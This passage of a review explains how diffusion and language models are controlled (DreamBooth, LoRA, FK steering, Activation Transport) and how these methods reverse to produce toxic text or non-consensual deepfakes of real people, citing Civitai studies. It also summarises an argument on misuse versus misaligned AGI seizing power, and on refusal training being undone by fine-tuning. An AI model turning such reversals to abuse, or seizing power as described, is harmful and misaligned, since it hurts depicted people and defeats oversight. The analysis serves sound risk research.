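3. Adjust v, and nothing else, to make the error of the estimate smaller.
4. Repeat, for 5,000 steps in their experiments.

The error is the same squared difference that the developers minimised in the original training. Afterwards the user can ask for "an oil painting of S*", or combine two learned words to draw one subject in the style of another. For comparison, Gal and colleagues asked people to describe each subject in up to 30 words, precisely enough for an artist to recreate it. Pictures generated from these descriptions missed details that the single learned vector captured, such as the colour pattern of a teapot. Pictures generated from the vector could still differ from the subject.

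Textual inversion can only produce what the frozen model can already draw. DreamBooth, by Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), fine-tunes the model itself on three to five pictures, each captioned "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare token. Ruiz and colleagues found that ordinary words such as "special" worked badly because the model first had to unlearn their meaning. Random strings such as "xxy5syt00" were no better, since the software may split them into single letters that already have strong associations. The word "dog" lets the model use what it has already learned about how dogs look and move.

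Fine-tuning on so few pictures has a side effect. The model gradually forgets other dogs, until "a dog" also produces the user's dog. To prevent this, Ruiz and colleagues have the original model generate about 1,000 pictures of "a dog" and include them in the training:

loss = error on the user's pictures + λ · error on the generated pictures

With λ = 1, about 1,000 training steps were enough. This took five minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

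DreamBooth produced much better likenesses than textual inversion. Ruiz and colleagues tested both methods on 30 subjects. People who compared the results judged DreamBooth more faithful to the subject in 68% of cases and textual inversion in 22%, with the rest undecided. They judged DreamBooth more faithful to the prompt in 81% of cases and textual inversion in 12%. On an automatic measure of likeness, real pictures scored 0.774, DreamBooth 0.668 and textual inversion 0.569.

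The test subjects were objects, toys and pets, so these figures do not measure how well either method reproduces a human face, where viewers notice small errors. The procedure is not specific to dogs, however, and people soon used it on faces. Some later methods need no fine-tuning for a new subject. The survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) describes one of them, FastComposer, which uses an image encoder instead.

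### Adapters

DreamBooth's main drawback is that it changes all the model's weights, so each new subject produces another copy of the model, several gigabytes in size. Adapters solve this problem. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) developed the most common kind of adapter, LoRA, for language models, and image-model users later adopted it.

Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. A LoRA adapter leaves such a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

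W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The adapter then trains

16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072

numbers, about 0.8% of the original. The product BA is still a full 4,096 by 4,096 grid, so the adapter can alter every entry of W. It cannot alter them independently, because the whole change has to be a sum of 16 simple patterns, each made by multiplying one column by one row. LoRA rests on the observation that useful changes to a trained model often have roughly this form.

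Training an adapter takes less memory because it has few numbers to adjust. Training software usually stores running averages of the gradient and of its square for every number it adjusts, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the memory these averages take up as a main reason for LoRA's invention. An adapter needs them only for its own numbers. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the count of trained numbers by a factor of 10,000 but the graphics memory by a factor of only 3, since the frozen model still has to fit in memory. That reduction was enough to let people personalise image models on home computers.

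Adapters are easy to share because they contain so few numbers. At two bytes per number, the adapter for this one matrix is 0.26 megabytes, compared with 34 for the matrix itself. Anyone who already has the base model needs to download only the adapter. The software can add BA to W in advance, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. It can also multiply BA by a strength setting or combine several adapters by adding them together, such as one for a person and one for a drawing style. Combined adapters may interfere with each other. An adapter generally works only with the base model it was trained for and closely related models.

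Because of these properties, one person with pictures can train an adapter once, and thousands of others can then apply it without any pictures or training of their own. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes the growing number of ready-made adapters on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and on Hugging Face, a general platform for AI models. Some shared adapters depict real people without their consent.

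### Editing by instruction

Users can control a diffusion model by telling it how to change an existing picture. *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) presents a model that edits a photo according to a written instruction. According to the survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024), it was the first model to learn editing from human instructions. To remove a hat, a user can write "remove the hat", which is more natural than the alternative of describing the whole picture without it.

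Training a diffusion model to edit pictures from written instructions was difficult because hardly anyone had collected pairs of pictures together with the instruction that turns one into the other. Brooks and colleagues generated this data, using the language model GPT-3 to write the instructions and matching captions and Stable Diffusion to make the pictures. They then trained a diffusion model to produce the second picture of each pair, conditioned on the first picture and the instruction. Although its training examples were artificial, the model also worked on real photos and human-written instructions.

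InstructPix2Pix is trained in advance, so it needs only one photo and a few seconds, whereas DreamBooth needs several pictures and a training run for every subject. InstructPix2Pix keeps the subject recognisable because it conditions every denoising step on the photo. However, an edit can spill over into parts of the picture that the user wanted to keep. A later method, FoI, first identifies the region that each instruction refers to and concentrates the change there.

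Editing by instruction also works without access to the model's weights, so companies can offer it through a website or app. ChatGPT and Gemini now accept a photo and a request to change it. Users of such services need almost no skill, and the edits they can make depend mostly on the provider's safeguards.

### Steering with a score

Sometimes a user can judge a picture but has no condition to give the model. In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) present FK steering, which needs only a reward: a program that gives any output x a score r(x). It aims for the distribution

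p(x) · exp(λr(x))

where λ sets how strongly the score counts. Preference training has the same target, with λ in place of 1/β, but FK steering leaves the weights alone and does its work during sampling:

1. Start several pictures from different noise. Singhal and colleagues call them particles and mostly use four.
2. After some denoising steps, have the model estimate what each finished picture would look like, and score the estimates.
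3. Draw a new set of four from the old set, at random but in favour of high scores. Promising pictures may appear several times, and poor ones tend to disappear.
4. Continue denoising. The copies diverge again because each step adds fresh randomness.
5. Repeat the scoring and drawing a few times, and keep the best finished picture.

Suppose the four scores at the first check are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. With λ = 10, the value Singhal and colleagues used, the weights exp(λr) are about 2.7, 7.4, 148 and 55. The third picture has about a 70% chance of filling each place in the new set, the fourth has about a 26% chance, and the first two share the rest.

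The main image test used ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, as the reward. The next table shows scores on GenEval, a benchmark of how well pictures match their prompts. "Best of four" means generating four pictures independently and keeping the one with the highest reward.

| Model | One picture | Best of four | FK steering, four particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
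| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 |

With steering, Stable Diffusion 2.1 beat both plain SDXL, which has about three times as many parameters, and a version of SDXL fine-tuned on human preferences, which scored 0.581. It was also faster, taking 9.1 seconds rather than 11.5. But more than three quarters of each gain in the table comes from just generating four images and choosing one.

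Redrawing the set partway through matters much more for rare outputs. Singhal and colleagues also steered MDLM, a small text diffusion model, towards toxic language to show how testers could look for rare but dangerous behaviour. Only 0.3% of its ordinary output was toxic. At that rate, eight independent tries would include a toxic one about 2.4% of the time, and choosing the best of eight gave 3.7%. FK steering with eight particles raised the rate to 64.7%. A second classifier, not used in the steering, labelled only 51.7% of the steered output toxic, so some of the text may have been toxic only by the first classifier's standard.

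An output that almost never appears by chance can therefore become the most common result without any retraining. But the user must control the sampling procedure, which in practice usually means using an open-weight model, and must have a reward that measures the right thing. Singhal and colleagues say the method's main limitation is its dependence on good rewards.

### Steering from examples

Classifier-free guidance works only for conditions the model was trained on. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Belkin and Wang, 2026) addresses targets that were not in the training, such as a new bird species for which the user has only pictures. Earlier methods for such targets used the gradients of a ready-made classifier at every step, which made sampling slow. The paper's method, NA-RFM, does the heavy computation once, before sampling, then applies two corrections at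 different stages of sampling.

The first correction applies while the picture is still mostly noise, when only coarse features matter, such as the overall layout of colours. The software summarises the example pictures by their average and main patterns of variation, and does the same for a general collection of pictures. It uses each summary to make a crude estimate of the clean picture, then adds a multiple of the difference between the two estimates.

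The second correction is activation steering, with the same technique for finding concept vectors that Beaglehole and colleagues applied to language models. (Belkin worked on both projects.) Here the software finds the target's direction v from the activations at one block, using labelled examples with a little added noise. During the later part of sampling it replaces the activations H at that block with

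H + w‖H‖v

where w is the steering strength and ‖H‖, the overall size of the activations, keeps the push in proportion. It then exaggerates the difference between the steered and unsteered estimates, as classifier-free guidance does. One vector serves for many steps because the direction changes little between moderate and low noise.

Wang and colleagues compared NA-RFM with TFG, a leading gradient-based method, by having a separate classifier check whether each picture showed the target:

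| Target | TFG | NA-RFM |
|---|---|---|
| Ten everyday classes, small pictures | 77.1% | 96.6% |
| Four ImageNet classes | 59.8% | 75.8% |
| Faces with a given gender and age | 82.3% | 96.0% |
| Faces with a given gender and hair colour | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| Four bird species, mostly new to the model | 2.2% | 14.1% |

On the ImageNet classes, preparation took about 25 minutes, after which each picture took 7.9 seconds, compared with 79.7 seconds for TFG. The time saved makes up for the preparation after about 22 pictures.

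NA-RFM's advantage comes partly from extra information, because it learns from labelled examples of the target, while TFG uses only an existing classifier. On faces, NA-RFM produced the target more often but did worse on the paper's measure of picture quality. The bird results are still poor, and for one species, the fairy tern, only 2.7% of pictures were correct. The vectors can also pick up incidental correlations in the training data. In the face collection, 97% of the blond people were women, so a vector for "blond" may also push towards "female". Blond men made up 1% of the collection, but NA-RFM produced them 68% of the time when asked to, compared with 47% for TFG.

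These tests used research models that take no prompt. Only one experiment used a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 2022. The experiment smoothly adjusted how blurred the background was, but it is weak evidence about the models most people use now.

### What each method asks of the user

The skill ratings in this table assume that the user relies on software and models that others have published.

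| Mechanism | Input needed | Skill needed | Ability gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance, negative prompt | Text and a scale setting | Very little | Closer match to the prompt, fewer unwanted features |
| ControlNet | A pose, edge or depth map | Some: running an open-weight model with add-ons | Choice of pose and layout |
| Textual inversion, DreamBooth | Three to five pictures | Moderate: a short training run | A particular subject in any scene |
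| Ready-made adapter | A downloaded file | Little to some | A subject or style that someone else has taught |
| Instruction-based editing | One photo and a sentence | Very little | Changes to an existing photo |
| FK steering | A program that scores outputs | High: programming | Outputs that the model rarely produces |
| NA-RFM | Labelled example pictures | High: research code | Targets for which the model has no label |

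## Can a method that removes harmful content also produce it?

In principle, a method that removes harmful content can usually produce it too. Changing the sign of the steering strength reverses additive steering, and swapping the two collections of text behind An and Han's token scores would reverse those scores. This symmetry is the main argument for worrying about control methods, but it doesn't show how well the reversed methods work in practice or who can use them.

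Activation Transport is a good test case because it works on both language and image models. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues developed the method at Apple. Their 2024 paper, *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, uses it to remove some kinds of content and add others.

### How Activation Transport works

The method starts from two sets of example sentences, a source and a target. To reduce toxicity, the source sentences are toxic and the target sentences are not. The software runs every sentence through the model and averages each activation over the tokens of the sentence. This gives one list of source values and one list of target values for every activation. The software sorts both lists, pairs the smallest value with the smallest and so on up to the largest, and fits a straight line through the pairs:

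T(a) = ωa + β

This is an affine map, a multiplication followed by an addition. The sorting comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. For single numbers, the cheapest way is normally to keep them in order. The fitted line is the one with the smallest squared error:

ω = Σ(aᵢ − m_a)(bᵢ − m_b) / Σ(aᵢ − m_a)²

β = m_b − ω·m_a

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the sorted source and target values, and m_a and m_b are their averages.

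Suppose one activation has the values 0, 1 and 2 on three source sentences and 4, 6 and 8 on three target sentences. The averages are 1 and 6. The slope is (2 + 0 + 2)/(1 + 0 + 1) = 2 and the intercept is 6 − 2 × 1 = 4, so

T(a) = 2a + 4

which sends 0, 1 and 2 to exactly 4, 6 and 8. Additive steering would add the difference between the averages, 5, and produce 5, 6 and 7. Those values have the right average but only half the right spread. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that this kind of mismatch can push activations outside the range the model met in training, which can damage its output.

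The user sets the strength λ between 0 and 1:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

The strength λ sets how far an activation moves toward its target, from no change at λ = 0 to the target itself at λ = 1. For example, an activation of 1 with a target of 6 becomes 3.5 at λ = 0.5. In most earlier methods, the strength multiplies a fixed vector and has no natural upper limit, so the user has to find a good value by trial and error. One of them, ITI-C, reduced toxicity best at a strength of 8 on one model and 3 on another.

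Now swap the two sets. The source values are 4, 6 and 8, the slope is 4/8 = 0.5 and the intercept is 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2. The new map is

T′(a) = 0.5a − 2

and it sends 4, 6 and 8 back to 0, 1 and 2. The calculation is the same whichever set happens to be the harmful one.

With real data the reversal is only approximate. The two slopes multiply to r², where r is the correlation between the two sorted lists, and r is 1 only if the pairs lie on a straight line. If the target values were 4, 6 and 11, the slopes would be 3.5 and about 0.27, with a product of about 0.94. Applying both maps in turn would change 0, 1 and 2 to about 0.06, 1 and 1.94. The results should stay close to the original values as long as the two lists have similar shapes.

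A change in one layer affects all the layers after it. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore fit the maps for the first layer, run the sentences again with those maps in place, fit the next layer's maps, and continue to the last layer. Someone who wanted the opposite effect would have to repeat this procedure with the sets swapped, but would not need a new method or a training run.

Each map consists of two numbers, and the maps for the layers that worked best in Gemma2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, take up only 0.91 megabytes. A user who fixes λ can also merge the maps into the model's weights. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives 1.5a + 2, which a linear layer just before it can absorb. The altered model then runs as fast as the original, and people who download it need no steering software. This makes it as easy to distribute a more toxic model as a less toxic one.

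### What the maps removed and what they added

Rodríguez and colleagues tested toxicity removal by giving two open-weight models 1,000 text openings known to draw toxic continuations and using a classifier to label the results. They tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. They measured any loss of general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects.

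| Measure | Model | Without the maps | With the maps | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | Gemma2-2B | 4.17% | 0.56% | −1.8 points |
| Toxic continuations | Llama3-8B | 5.80% | 1.35% | −0.8 points |
| Correct TruthfulQA answers | Gemma2-2B | 21.1% | 26.0% | −1.6 points |
| Correct TruthfulQA answers | Llama3-8B | 25.5% | 33.2% | −0.6 points |

The first row shows toxicity falling by a factor of 7.5, while Gemma2-2B's MMLU score fell from 53.1 to 51.3. The reduction was smaller, a factor of about 3, when a language model replaced the classifier as the judge. It labelled 13.4% of Gemma2-2B's original continuations toxic and 4.1% of the steered ones. The slope also contributed little here, since a version that only shifted the average brought toxicity down to 0.54%.

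The slope mattered more for adding content. For each of seven concepts (football, cloud, baby, church, book, flower and balloon), Rodríguez and colleagues used 700 sentences containing the concept as the target and 700 sentences about other things as the source. At λ = 1, a language model judge detected the concept in a median of 87% of Gemma2-2B's sentences across the seven concepts, and the text was still reasonably fluent. Above 1, the concept appeared less often and fluency fell quickly. The version without the slope worked best at a λ of about 2.5, so its user would have had to search for the right setting.

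In the football examples, raising the strength setting λ moved the text closer to football. The unsteered model continued "Once upon a time" with an old man who gathers mushrooms in a forest. At λ = 0.5 the story was about a woman who plays soccer with her friends on Saturdays, and at λ = 1 the output was a history of football.

For images, both sets consisted of prompts, so nobody had to collect pictures. Rodríguez and colleagues used 2,048 ordinary captions as the source set and the same captions with style words added, such as "watercolour" or "cyberpunk", as the target set. On SDXL, the share of pictures that a classifier recognised as having the chosen style rose from about 12% to about 95% at λ = 1. The pictures kept about 80% of their measured similarity to the original caption.

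They then reversed the procedure to remove things. The source was now the captions with an added pink elephant, white bear or gorilla, and the target was the plain captions. As with "no hat", a prompt that rules out a pink elephant often produces one, but with these maps the elephant gradually disappeared as λ increased.

The same team used the same method on the same image models to add content in one experiment and remove it in the next, by swapping the roles of the two sets. This is good evidence that the method works in both directions, but weaker evidence that it can produce harmful content, because the added concepts and styles were all harmless and the team didn't test adding and removing the same concept. We can only guess whether a map from non-toxic to toxic text would work as well as the reverse.

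The loss in general ability, two points on an academic exam, would probably not deter someone who wants abusive text. But that loss was measured when steering away from toxicity, and Braun and colleagues found that steering towards toxicity degraded the text sooner than steering towards other properties.

### Where the symmetry breaks

Removing harmful content is easier than producing it, even with the same formula. Of 1,000 continuations by Gemma2-2B, about 42 were toxic, and the maps had to change about 36 of them to reach the reported result. Making toxic output the norm would mean changing most of the other 958. Text can also be inoffensive in many more ways than it can be offensive, so a crude push away from toxicity can succeed where an equally crude push towards it fails. An and Han's lopsided toxicity results fit this explanation, although safety tuning may also have contributed.

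Even Activation Transport treats removing and adding a concept slightly differently. For removal, it by default leaves an activation unchanged if the value lies outside the range seen in the source sentences, because a line fitted to a few hundred examples is unreliable there. For addition, it applies the map to all values. In the worked example, an activation of 5 would stay at 5 under the removal setting but become 14 under the addition setting. Users can change this default, so it provides no protection.

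Some methods are designed only for removal. AURA, which Rodríguez and colleagues used for comparison, finds the activations that best distinguish toxic from non-toxic sentences and reduces them. It cut toxicity from 4.17% to 2.12% on Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 1.90% on Llama3-8B, with almost no change in MMLU scores. Rodríguez and colleagues left it out of their experiments on adding concepts because it isn't designed for that. A blunter option replaces an activation with a constant. If every value becomes 6, no later calculation can recover whether it was 0, 1 or 2. But a removal method that cannot be reversed offers little protection while reversible ones are public and people can still download the original weights.

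A more important limit is what the model has learned. Steering moves activations towards patterns that the later layers must turn into words or pictures, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. In the bird experiment by Wang and colleagues, three of the four species were absent from the model's training data, and steering seldom produced the right bird. It did best with one of the absent species, the scarlet macaw, at 28.1%, so absence from the training data made success uncommon but not impossible.

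The failures were often near misses. When Wang and colleagues steered a model towards the kuvasz, a large white dog, a classifier labelled 30.5% of the pictures as kuvasz and 71.1% as either kuvasz or one of three similar-looking breeds. Whether a near miss is good enough depends on the harm. Someone who wants generic abuse or nudity may be satisfied with anything in the right category, but someone who wants a fake picture of a particular person needs that person's face. Steering alone is therefore a poor tool for depicting private individuals, whom the model has probably never learned, and DreamBooth and adapters fill this gap.

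The need for example data does not always make misuse much harder. Removing toxicity with Activation Transport already requires a set of toxic sentences, and someone who reverses the method can use the same set as the target. If a team publishes its data along with its method, others have both the examples and the technique for producing toxic text. Examples are harder to get for harms that nobody has tried to remove, because no ready-made collection exists. For concepts that the model can already draw from a prompt, examples take almost no effort to produce, as in the style experiment. But the user could simply prompt for those concepts, so the map mostly adds finer control over strength. It could add more where a model has learned a concept but will not produce it when prompted.

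In practice, who can access the model's activations matters most. A company that runs its model on its own servers can apply a removal map for every user, and users can't apply the reverse map because they can't access the activations. With an open-weight model, anyone who can apply the map can also apply its reverse. Publishing the method can therefore favour the defender when the model is hosted, but neither side when its weights are open.

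### What the developers say about misuse

People who build control methods have acknowledged for years that their methods could also produce harmful content, usually in a paragraph near the end of a paper. In 2022, Li and colleagues wrote that control over Diffusion-LM could make language models less toxic and more truthful, but could also enable "more powerful targeted disinformation". They suggested watermarking the output, and noted that a watermark is itself a controlled property because the text has to be both detectable and fluent.

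Rodríguez and colleagues say that their method could in theory reduce or induce any concept, and could therefore lead to tools for censorship or misinformation. The risk of censorship means that removal can itself be harmful. The maps that remove a pink elephant from a picture might also remove a protest or a flag, and a government could require a provider to install them where users would never see them. Rodríguez and colleagues also warn developers against treating steering as a substitute for clean training data and other alignment work.

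By 2026, papers routinely raised this concern. Wang and colleagues write that better control can help with content creation and accessibility but also increases the risk of misuse, and they call for responsible work on both generation and detection. An and Han give a more concrete warning in the same year, about tables built from harmful text.

These statements agree that the methods could also be used to produce harmful content, but differ on the harm and the remedy. Li and colleagues worry about disinformation and propose watermarks, Rodríguez and colleagues also raise censorship as a concern, and Wang and colleagues name no particular misuse. None of the three teams estimates the size of the risk or tests the harmful use. Some conferences require such statements, which is another reason not to read much into their presence. The statements are good evidence that the developers see no technical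 barrier to reversing their methods, but poor evidence that anyone has done so or that it would be worth the effort.

There is also a case that finer control over toxicity will do more good than harm. Developers can use it to remove toxic output, and testers can use FK steering to find rare failures before release, while someone who only wants a page of abuse can already write it by hand. This argument is convincing for harms that need little skill, such as insults, but less convincing when the method produces something the person could not easily make, such as a realistic picture.

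### Does making AI follow intentions make it easier to misuse?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make the most general version of the argument in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as future AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. They call an AI system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity to pursue its own goals, while an aligned one would give enormous power to whoever directs it. They say the same tradeoff might exist for current systems, with less severe risks on both sides.

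One version of the argument relies only on the definition of alignment. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want, so it will also carry out their bad intentions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whose goals count. An AGI aligned with one company may disregard everybody else, but if it is aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, the definition no longer implies misuse. Alignment also comes in degrees. Partial alignment might prevent a takeover without making the system easy to abuse, or it might permit abuse without preventing a takeover.

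They also distinguish two ways in which a system can stay in line with people's goals:

- **Static alignment** means that the system's goals match the goals people have now, and stay as they are if those people later change their minds.
- **Dynamic alignment** means that the system's goals keep matching as people's goals change.

If developers align an assistant with their wish to cure diseases and later decide to build a weapon, a statically aligned assistant will keep working on cures, while a dynamically aligned one will help build the weapon. Dynamic alignment therefore allows more misuse, including plans with many steps. But if the developers discover that they asked for the wrong thing, a statically aligned assistant will keep pursuing it, so static alignment can turn into misalignment.

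Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open whether current training produces the dynamic or the static kind. Teaching a model to follow arbitrary instructions looks dynamic, while training it on a fixed set of human preferences looks static. Activation Transport can resemble either, though the analogy is loose because it controls properties of the output, not goals. A provider that merges a toxicity map into the weights of a hosted model fixes the target, but a user running the same software on their own machine can change the target at any time.

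Their main argument is that, in practice, an AI system without alignment techniques is too unpredictable to carry out anyone's plans, so catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model a better source of accurate information, including dangerous information. Training for harmlessness works against this, but they argue that a model without the helpfulness training would be much less dangerous to begin with. They point out that Anthropic researchers admitted in 2022 that constitutional AI, a form of preference training in which a language model provides the feedback, makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

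Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that who can misuse a technique depends on the access it requires. A jailbreak needs only prompts, preference training needs at least a fine-tuning service, and activation steering needs the model's weights, which only its designers have unless the weights are public or stolen. They consider open weights the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse.

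This focus on access makes the designers possible misusers too. They have access to every technique and the most skill in applying it, and a government or employer could pressure them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that good character or tight supervision might prevent abuse by designers, but consider it dangerous to rely on either.

They also address the objection that developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests. They reply that users keep finding ways around such training and that a little further fine-tuning can overwrite it. They likewise doubt that aligning an AGI with everyone would be enough in practice, because one group could later realign it with its own goals.

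Another objection is that an AGI with the firm goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. The reply is that this would help, but developers will probably achieve it only partly. Customers may not want an assistant that resists their instructions. Some safety research also aims for corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system from outside, but this could also let people make harmful changes.

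If aligning AGI makes it easier to misuse, the case for aligning it depends on how dangerous a misaligned AGI would be, which is disputed. Some philosophers doubt that seeking extreme power would serve most goals better than seeking a moderate amount. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that extreme power would serve open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, and that a sufficiently superior AGI could acquire power easily. Others expect AGI to act on a collection of learned habits instead of one overriding goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that such a system could probably still plan, and that habits can also favour gaining power. They consider the danger credible but not established.

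The argument's weakest step, when applied to today's models, is the claim that misuse is very hard without alignment. This claim is plausible for long plans. If a poorly controlled system does what its user wants one time in 20, a ten-step plan with no chance to check and retry between steps would succeed about once in ten trillion attempts. But a person who wants a single insulting message or fake picture can generate 20 and keep the best. For such harms, better control saves time and effort, but the user could often have managed without it. The argument is therefore stronger for autonomous agents than for the text and image generators that most control methods have been applied to so far.

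Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not conclude that researchers should stop working on alignment, because it may be worth its risks. They favour research on robustness, which makes a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs without giving anyone a new way to redirect it. They also favour social measures, such as independent risk assessments and less competitive pressure on developers, because these can reduce both misuse and misalignment.

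They also propose that technical papers on alignment should routinely assess whether the technique helps malicious users. A useful assessment of Activation Transport would swap the toxic and non-toxic sentences, run the reversed maps on models with and without safety tuning, and compare the results with what a plain prompt can produce.

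## How has control over image models been used to abuse real people?

People have used adapters and editing tools to make non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Nobody knows how many of these images exist, because someone who makes one on a home computer leaves no public trace unless they share it. Researchers instead count the adapters people upload, the requests they post or type, and the images that analysts and victims report.

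### Adapters of real people

Most of the evidence on adapters comes from Civitai, where creators tag the models they upload. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every model tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 each. LoRA adapters made up 80% of them. Nearly all the models were meant to produce photorealistic images of an identifiable person, whose name was usually in the title. The researchers worked only from tags, descriptions and usage figures, and for ethical reasons they generated no images. Their data measure how many models were available and how often people downloaded them, but not how people used them.

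The first of these models appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai opened, and by December 2024 users were adding almost 2,400 a month. The pace picked up noticeably in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a family of open-weight models that made better pictures than earlier ones. Of the Flux adapters from December 2024 that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai, 44.3% depicted real people. The timing suggests that a better base model encourages people to make more of these adapters, though it doesn't rule out other causes.

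Another study reached almost the same total using a different method. For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), Wagner and Cetinic collected data on the models published on Civitai up to January 2025, which included 221,304 adapters and 9,948 complete models. Of the adapters, 33,804 (15.27%) carried a "person of interest" flag, which marks models of real individuals. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites this percentage for 221,304 Civitai assets, all of which were adapters. Wagner and Cetinic's study and the previous one cover the same site at nearly the same time, so they presumably describe many of the same files, and adding their totals would be a mistake.

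It is much harder to tell how many of these adapters were meant for sexual pictures. In the study by Hawkins and colleagues, creators had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy", but only 77 models "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). Creators had a reason to keep the labels mild, because Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on the site, though its rules did not clearly prohibit models that could make them. Some creators hinted at the purpose anyway, and one wrote that the explicit training pictures made the model's output tend to be explicit too.

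Hawkins and colleagues also checked by hand a smaller sample of 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out rarely used ones. From the names and descriptions, they judged that 2,081 were meant to depict a real person, 1,884 of them on Civitai. (They print a total of 2,083, but their counts for the two families add up to 2,081.) None of the descriptions mentioned the person's consent. Only 257 of these models also counted as openly sexual, mostly because the person depicted works in adult films.

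The same adapter of an actor can be used to make sexual images, parody or fan art, so the tags can't establish how much sexual use there was. They do show that thousands of people's likenesses were available to anyone, with no sign that those people had agreed.

Making a new adapter requires few pictures and little training time. Some creators reported using as few as 20 pictures of the person, although some of the most popular adapters used around 200. The often-repeated training time of 15 minutes comes from a video tutorial, which also calls for a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Hawkins and colleagues did not time the process. The 15-minute figure is plausible, given how quickly DreamBooth trained, but it excludes the time spent collecting pictures and setting up the software.

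Wagner and Cetinic also studied more than 40 million pictures from across the site. The share rated not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Most of this is weak evidence about the abuse of real people, because the pictures include anime characters and invented faces, and rating software is more likely to wrongly rate pictures of women as explicit. A more direct sign of interest is the name of one of the six most downloaded adapters, which referred to "nudifying", or making a clothed person in a photo appear naked. The adapter had about 363,000 downloads.

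Automatic captioning may introduce sexual content that people training an adapter didn't ask for. Each training picture needs a caption, and many people generate captions with software whose vocabulary comes from an anime image board with many sexual terms. Wagner and Cetinic found tags from this vocabulary in 42.6% of the adapters of real people for which they had the relevant data. Many of these tags are harmless, such as "red dress", so the share of adapters affected is at most 42.6% and probably much lower.

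### Paying someone else to make one

A person who lacks the skill or patience to train an adapter can pay for one. Civitai had a feature called Bounties, where users described what they wanted and offered the site's virtual currency for the best entry. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 of these requests, made from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA adapter and 30% for finished images. Nearly half of all requests were sexual, and that share was still rising at the end of the period.

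Requests for real people were a small part of this market. Ghosh and colleagues found 323, or 6.7%, and classed only 24 as explicit. The other 299 are not necessarily harmless, because the classification is based on the request's wording and example pictures, and a finished adapter can produce any number of other pictures in private. However, there is no evidence that most of these buyers wanted sexual pictures.

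The count of 24 may also be too low. GPT-4.1 made the first selection, and a human annotator checked only the requests it had selected, so any that it missed were not counted. When a request included explicit example pictures, the researchers gave the model only the title and description, because it refuses to process such pictures. The model could easily have missed a request whose pictures showed a real person but whose text didn't name them.

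The prices were low. Buyers paid an average of $6.00 for sexual requests of all kinds and $5.30 for the rest. Recorded payments across the whole market came to about $27,000, but some buyers arranged further payments in the comments, which the data do not include. Price was evidently not much of an obstacle for anyone who wanted an adapter of a particular person, and the people who made the adapters can't have earned much from them.

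The most active 20% of requesters posted about 56% of the requests for real people, compared with 49% of the sexual requests. Activity seems similarly concentrated among the uploaders that Hawkins and colleagues studied. One of the 2,804 users who had uploaded the celebrity models had uploaded 975 of them, though almost half had shared just one.

Four buyers claimed that the person in the request was themselves or their spouse, one of them only after other users had questioned the request. Ghosh and colleagues point out that such claims are hard to verify and that a spouse would have had no way to confirm or deny consent. Civitai displayed a notice on 86% of the non-explicit requests for real people, but on only 14 of the 24 explicit ones (58%). The notice stated that only non-sexual images were allowed and offered the person a way to request removal.

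### Beyond one site

These counts all end before Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. The most recent broad survey, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), covers eight sites up to May 2026. It found 23,947 image models whose creators openly advertised something that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. About 95% of these were LoRA adapters, and three quarters offered sexual or nude content. Only 935, or 3.9%, offered the likeness of a real person.

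The studies measured different things, so the drop from more than 33,000 to 935 doesn't show that the ban succeeded. The earlier ones counted every adapter with a tag or flag for a real person. *Monet* searched for 99 keywords taken from the sites' rules, then kept only the models that a language model classified as harmful with the highest confidence. This search can miss an adapter labelled only with a person's name. The classifier was right 90% of the time in a check of 500 models, but that figure covers all kinds of harm and doesn't measure how many adapters of real people the keywords missed.

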